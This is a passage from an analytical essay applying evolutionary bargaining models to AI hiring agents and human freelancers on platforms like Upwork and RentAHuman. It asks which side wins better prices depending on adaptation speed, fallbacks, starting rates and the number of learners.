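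On the other side, Upwork's chief executive told Semafor that agents come to the site because they have been asked to do things they often cannot do on their own. Such an agent cannot fall back on doing the work itself. Upwork's advertising gives the example of a founder who needs someone to test a feature before it ships, when a delay could be expensive. Failing to reach a deal probably does the client little harm when the work is routine and many people can do it, and a lot when the work is specialised or late. Routine work therefore favours the agents whatever their speed. When the work is specialised or late, whether speed helps them depends on how the gain is split.

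Failing to reach a deal did little harm in Anthropic's office market, where Claude agents traded employees' belongings. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listings. Most listings therefore ended without a sale, and the owners presumably kept their things.

### What freelancers ask for at the start

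Starting mixes in real markets are uneven because people arrive with prices in mind. On RentAHuman, according to Built In, workers must list an hourly rate before any agent contacts them. If most of them list the higher of two customary prices, an agent that adjusts at once does best by paying it. That would help the freelancers in the first job and, if nearly all of them listed the higher price, even in the second.

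A weak norm of equal splitting can leave freelancers with more than a strong one if the agents hiring them have no fallback. Suppose that the possible prices in the first job are $90, $100 and $110, and that every freelancer asks for $100 or $110. If more than 80 per cent ask for $100, the agents do best by insisting on $100 too, and the gain is split equally. If only 75 per cent do, an agent that insists on $100 gets 5 units three times out of four, an average of 3.75. Paying up to $110 is better because it always gets the agent 4 units, so freelancers learn to ask for $110. With a fallback of 3 units, insisting on $100 earns the agents an average of 4.5, and the gain is split equally again.

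If AI agents demand as little as Anthropic's models did in Nash demand games, most of them will start as conceders. This puts them at a disadvantage if they adapt slowly, but matters less if they adapt fast.

Posted prices also change who meets whom. In the models, a freelancer who asks for $110 is as likely to meet a client as one who asks for $90, but an agent that can see every rate can contact the cheapest suitable person. Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human*, citing *WIRED*, reports that more than 518,000 people had signed up for RentAHuman by the middle of February 2026, while agents and other customers had posted just over 11,000 tasks. If each task needs one person, about 2 per cent of those people could do all the work. Some are surely inactive or live too far away to do the physical tasks. Even so, freelancers who hold out for a higher rate would hardly ever get work in such a market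 as long as a small fraction accept less. The low price would come from competition among workers, and it would be the same if the agents learned slowly.

The models fit better where freelancers are scarce, or where prices are set only through negotiation. A shortage of work could push the share of freelancers ready to accept $90 past the tipping point even in the first job. This condition therefore probably favours the agents in types of work with many freelancers, and the freelancers in types of work with few.

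### How many people a deal involves

Most freelance contracts have one client and one freelancer, so the two-player tipping point applies even when an agent deals separately with many freelancers. The reversal that Gokhale and Traulsen found in larger groups requires one concession to secure the benefit for everybody, which seems rare in hiring.

Some deals fail unless several people agree. Suppose a client needs a designer, a programmer and a tester, each part offers the same gain, and the project is worthless if any part is missing. An agent that insists on $90 for every part succeeds only if all three freelancers accept. The table shows what share of freelancers must be ready to concede before insisting on $90 is the agent's better choice.

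| Freelancers needed | First job | Second job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 11% |
| 2 | 82% | 33% |
| 3 | 87% | 48% |
| 4 | 90% | 58% |

With four freelancers, the tipping point is above one half in both jobs, so the fast side loses its advantage even in the second. Upwork's chief executive told Semafor that companies have to break work into smaller units to get the most out of freelancers. This helps the agents if the client can use each unit without the others, because it turns the last row of this table into the first. If the client still needs every unit, it helps the freelancers by adding people whose agreement the client needs.

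A single operator running the agents of many clients could plan ahead, which nobody in the models does. Amadae and Watts describe their agents as rational but too short-sighted to look beyond the best reply in their next meeting. In the first job, a company that controlled all buying agents on a platform could do better by insisting on $90 from the start. It would earn 3 units per deal instead of 4 at first, but more freelancers would accept $90 as they learned that nobody pays $110. Once more than two thirds accepted, the company would earn more than 4 units per deal, and eventually it would earn 6. A single client could not do this, because one client's insistence on $90 would not change what freelancers expect.

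The result also depends on whether the agents pool their experience across freelancers. If they instead adapt to each freelancer separately, as the symbionts in Damore and Gore's model adapt to their own host, the slow side wins in both jobs. Large platforms hold records of individuals as well as averages, so either arrangement is possible.

### Where the agents' speed comes from

The example assumes that agents adapt eight times as fast as people. Whether they do depends on which of the finite-population model's four sources of speed one considers. The last column of the table is a judgement, because no study has measured these quantities in the same market.

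| Source of speed in the model | Counterpart for AI agents | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter generations | How often the demand is reconsidered, through memory, new instructions or retraining | Faster if agents pool experience, otherwise unclear |
| More frequent mutation | How often the agent tries a different demand | Could be higher, with little effect |
| Stronger selection | How far good and bad results change the demand | Unclear, and possibly weaker |
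| Larger population | How many learners change independently | Probably fewer |

An agent with a memory could reconsider its strategy after every deal, but it needs deals to learn from. A client who posts two jobs a year and gets 20 proposals for each sees 40 asking prices a year, while a freelancer who sends 20 proposals a month sees 240 answers a year. If each client's agent learned only from its own history, freelancers would have six times as much experience and would probably adapt faster, as minority members do in models of groups with unequal sizes. Agents would adapt faster if someone combined the experience of many clients, in a shared database or by retraining the model on results. Upwork does not say in its announcement whether this happens or how often the underlying models change.

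Exploration is the easiest source of faster adaptation to increase, since a company can instruct its agents to try unusual prices. But in the model of Veller and colleagues, a higher mutation rate has almost no effect on who wins in bargaining. Mutations in that model are random, whereas a company that tests prices and keeps whatever works is also responding more strongly to payoffs, so its agents would count as a population under stronger selection.

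The evidence on responsiveness conflicts. Language models in the naming game dropped a choice almost every time it failed, while models negotiating over a price mostly ignored changes in their own bargaining position. Upwork's assistant, Uma, helps clients write job posts and freelancers write proposals. Eurofound's *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global ToS* reports complaints from many users that it feels generic and does not use live data from the platform, which an assistant would need to respond to changes in the going rate.

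People may respond more strongly because they have more at stake. Veller and colleagues treat higher stakes as stronger selection, citing the example of a rabbit that runs for its life while the fox runs only for its dinner. A freelancer's rate determines their income, but for a client it is often one expense among many. If agents reconsider eight times as often and each freelancer reacts four times as strongly to the same loss, the agents adapt only twice as fast as the freelancers.

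Freelancers also use AI. Uma serves both them and clients, though Eurofound notes that freelancers on the basic plan get a limited number of queries a week, while those who pay for a higher plan get unlimited use. Upwork's new service connects to Claude, ChatGPT and Cursor for both groups. If both sides rely on the same few models, they should adapt at more similar speeds, and any remaining gap may be between freelancers who pay for better tools and those who do not. The fallback and the starting mix would then affect the bargaining outcome more than speed does.

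### Agents with fixed instructions

One objection is that the agents are the slow side, because an agent follows its owner's instruction until the owner changes it. An agent told never to pay more than $90 does not learn from failure, whereas the freelancer on the other side does. On this view, all the predictions about the agents should be reversed.

The argument is correct for instructions of that kind. Suppose again that half of the agents insist on $90 and half will pay $110, but that these limits stay fixed while the freelancers adjust. In the first job, accepting $90 guarantees a freelancer 4 units, while holding out for $110 gives 3 on average, so freelancers learn to accept $90. Owners whose agents insist on $90 then get 6 units and the others get 4, so when owners eventually compare results, the others switch to $90. In the second job, holding out gives a freelancer 4.5 units on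 average and accepting gives 1, so freelancers learn to hold out. Agents that insist on $90 then get no deals, and their owners eventually raise the limit. The agents end up with the better price in the first job and the worse one in the second, the opposite of the earlier result.

But instructions often leave the price open. Upwork published four examples of what people might ask their agents to do, such as posting a job and summarising the proposals as they arrive, and none of them names a price. An agent told to find the best offer has a fixed instruction, but its demand changes whenever the offers change. If all agents followed that rule, the agents' side would adapt almost immediately, even if no owner edited an instruction and no developer retrained a model.

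Owners may also have less influence on an agent's demands than they think. In Anthropic's market, some employees asked their agents to be polite and others told them to negotiate aggressively. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold, what sellers earned or what buyers paid, and that the choice of model mattered more. If this holds elsewhere, the developer's decisions about the model determine agents' demands, and the agent population changes when a new model comes out. However, the experiment was small and could have missed a modest effect of the instructions.

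The speed of an agent can also differ from the speed at which its population adapts. As in the biological models, a population whose members never learn can still adapt, in this case if owners copy the instructions that work or switch to a different agent. How fast this happens depends on how often people look at the results. One client quoted by Upwork, the founder of a company called Populosof, says that every action that changes anything requires his explicit confirmation. If he also decides on the price, his agent saves him time, but the bargaining adapts at a human pace, and the two sides may adapt equally fast.

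The objection therefore applies to some real agents, those whose owners set firm price limits and rarely revise them. Other agents are free to follow the market. Published accounts of these services give examples of both kinds of control but no figures on how common each is, so which side adapts faster has to be checked for each market. A simple check is to change the going rate and see which side's demands move first.

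### How many learners there are

The long-run results depend on how many independent learners each side has. A platform may have thousands of buying agents, but if they all run on a few models and change only when those models change, they count as a few learners. Freelancers still count as many learners even if some copy each other, so the agents' side is more likely to drift.

The calculation below applies the takeover formula from the section on drift to ten learners on the agents' side. Payoffs are in the example's units, the selection strength is 0.1, and one revision in a hundred is a random switch. The calculation assumes that after the agents' side switches, the freelancers adjust before it switches back.

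| | First job | Second job |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one learner's switch to paying $110 spreads to all ten, when the price is $90 | 5.1% | 0.3% |
| Chance that one learner's switch to insisting on $90 spreads to all ten, when the price is $110 | 1.4% | 6.3% |
| Share of time at $90 in the long run | 22% | 95% |

In the first job, an agent loses 2 units if it pays $110 by mistake and 4 if it insists on $90 by mistake, so the agents' side gives up the low price more easily than it wins it back. In the second job, the same mistakes lead to losses of 8 units and 1 unit, so the agents' side mostly keeps the low price.

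In the long run, the winners are thus the same as in the example with fast agents. The reversal described in the section on drift does not occur, because these agents are fast only in how often they reconsider. Reconsidering often helps them in the second job at first, and their small number helps them there later.

The time needed to reach the long run depends on what counts as a revision. With the numbers above, the agents' side abandons a price after 160 to 3,200 rounds, depending on the job and the price, where each learner reconsiders once per round. This takes between five months and nine years if the learners are systems that adjust daily, and between 13 and 270 years if they are models that change once a month. The market will be very different by the end of the longer period.

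Model updates may not resemble drift, because a single release can change many agents at once. If a new version is more agreeable, many agents may start paying $110 on the same day. Whether the price returns to $90 then depends on how quickly the freelancers notice. In the first job, unless more than a third of them started holding out for $110 before the next version arrived, the agents would have reason to insist on $90 again.

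If each client's agent learns from its own memory instead, there are as many learners as clients. Both sides are then too large for random drift to move them off the price they first settle on, so that price lasts until something outside the model changes it, such as a new fallback or a new kind of client.
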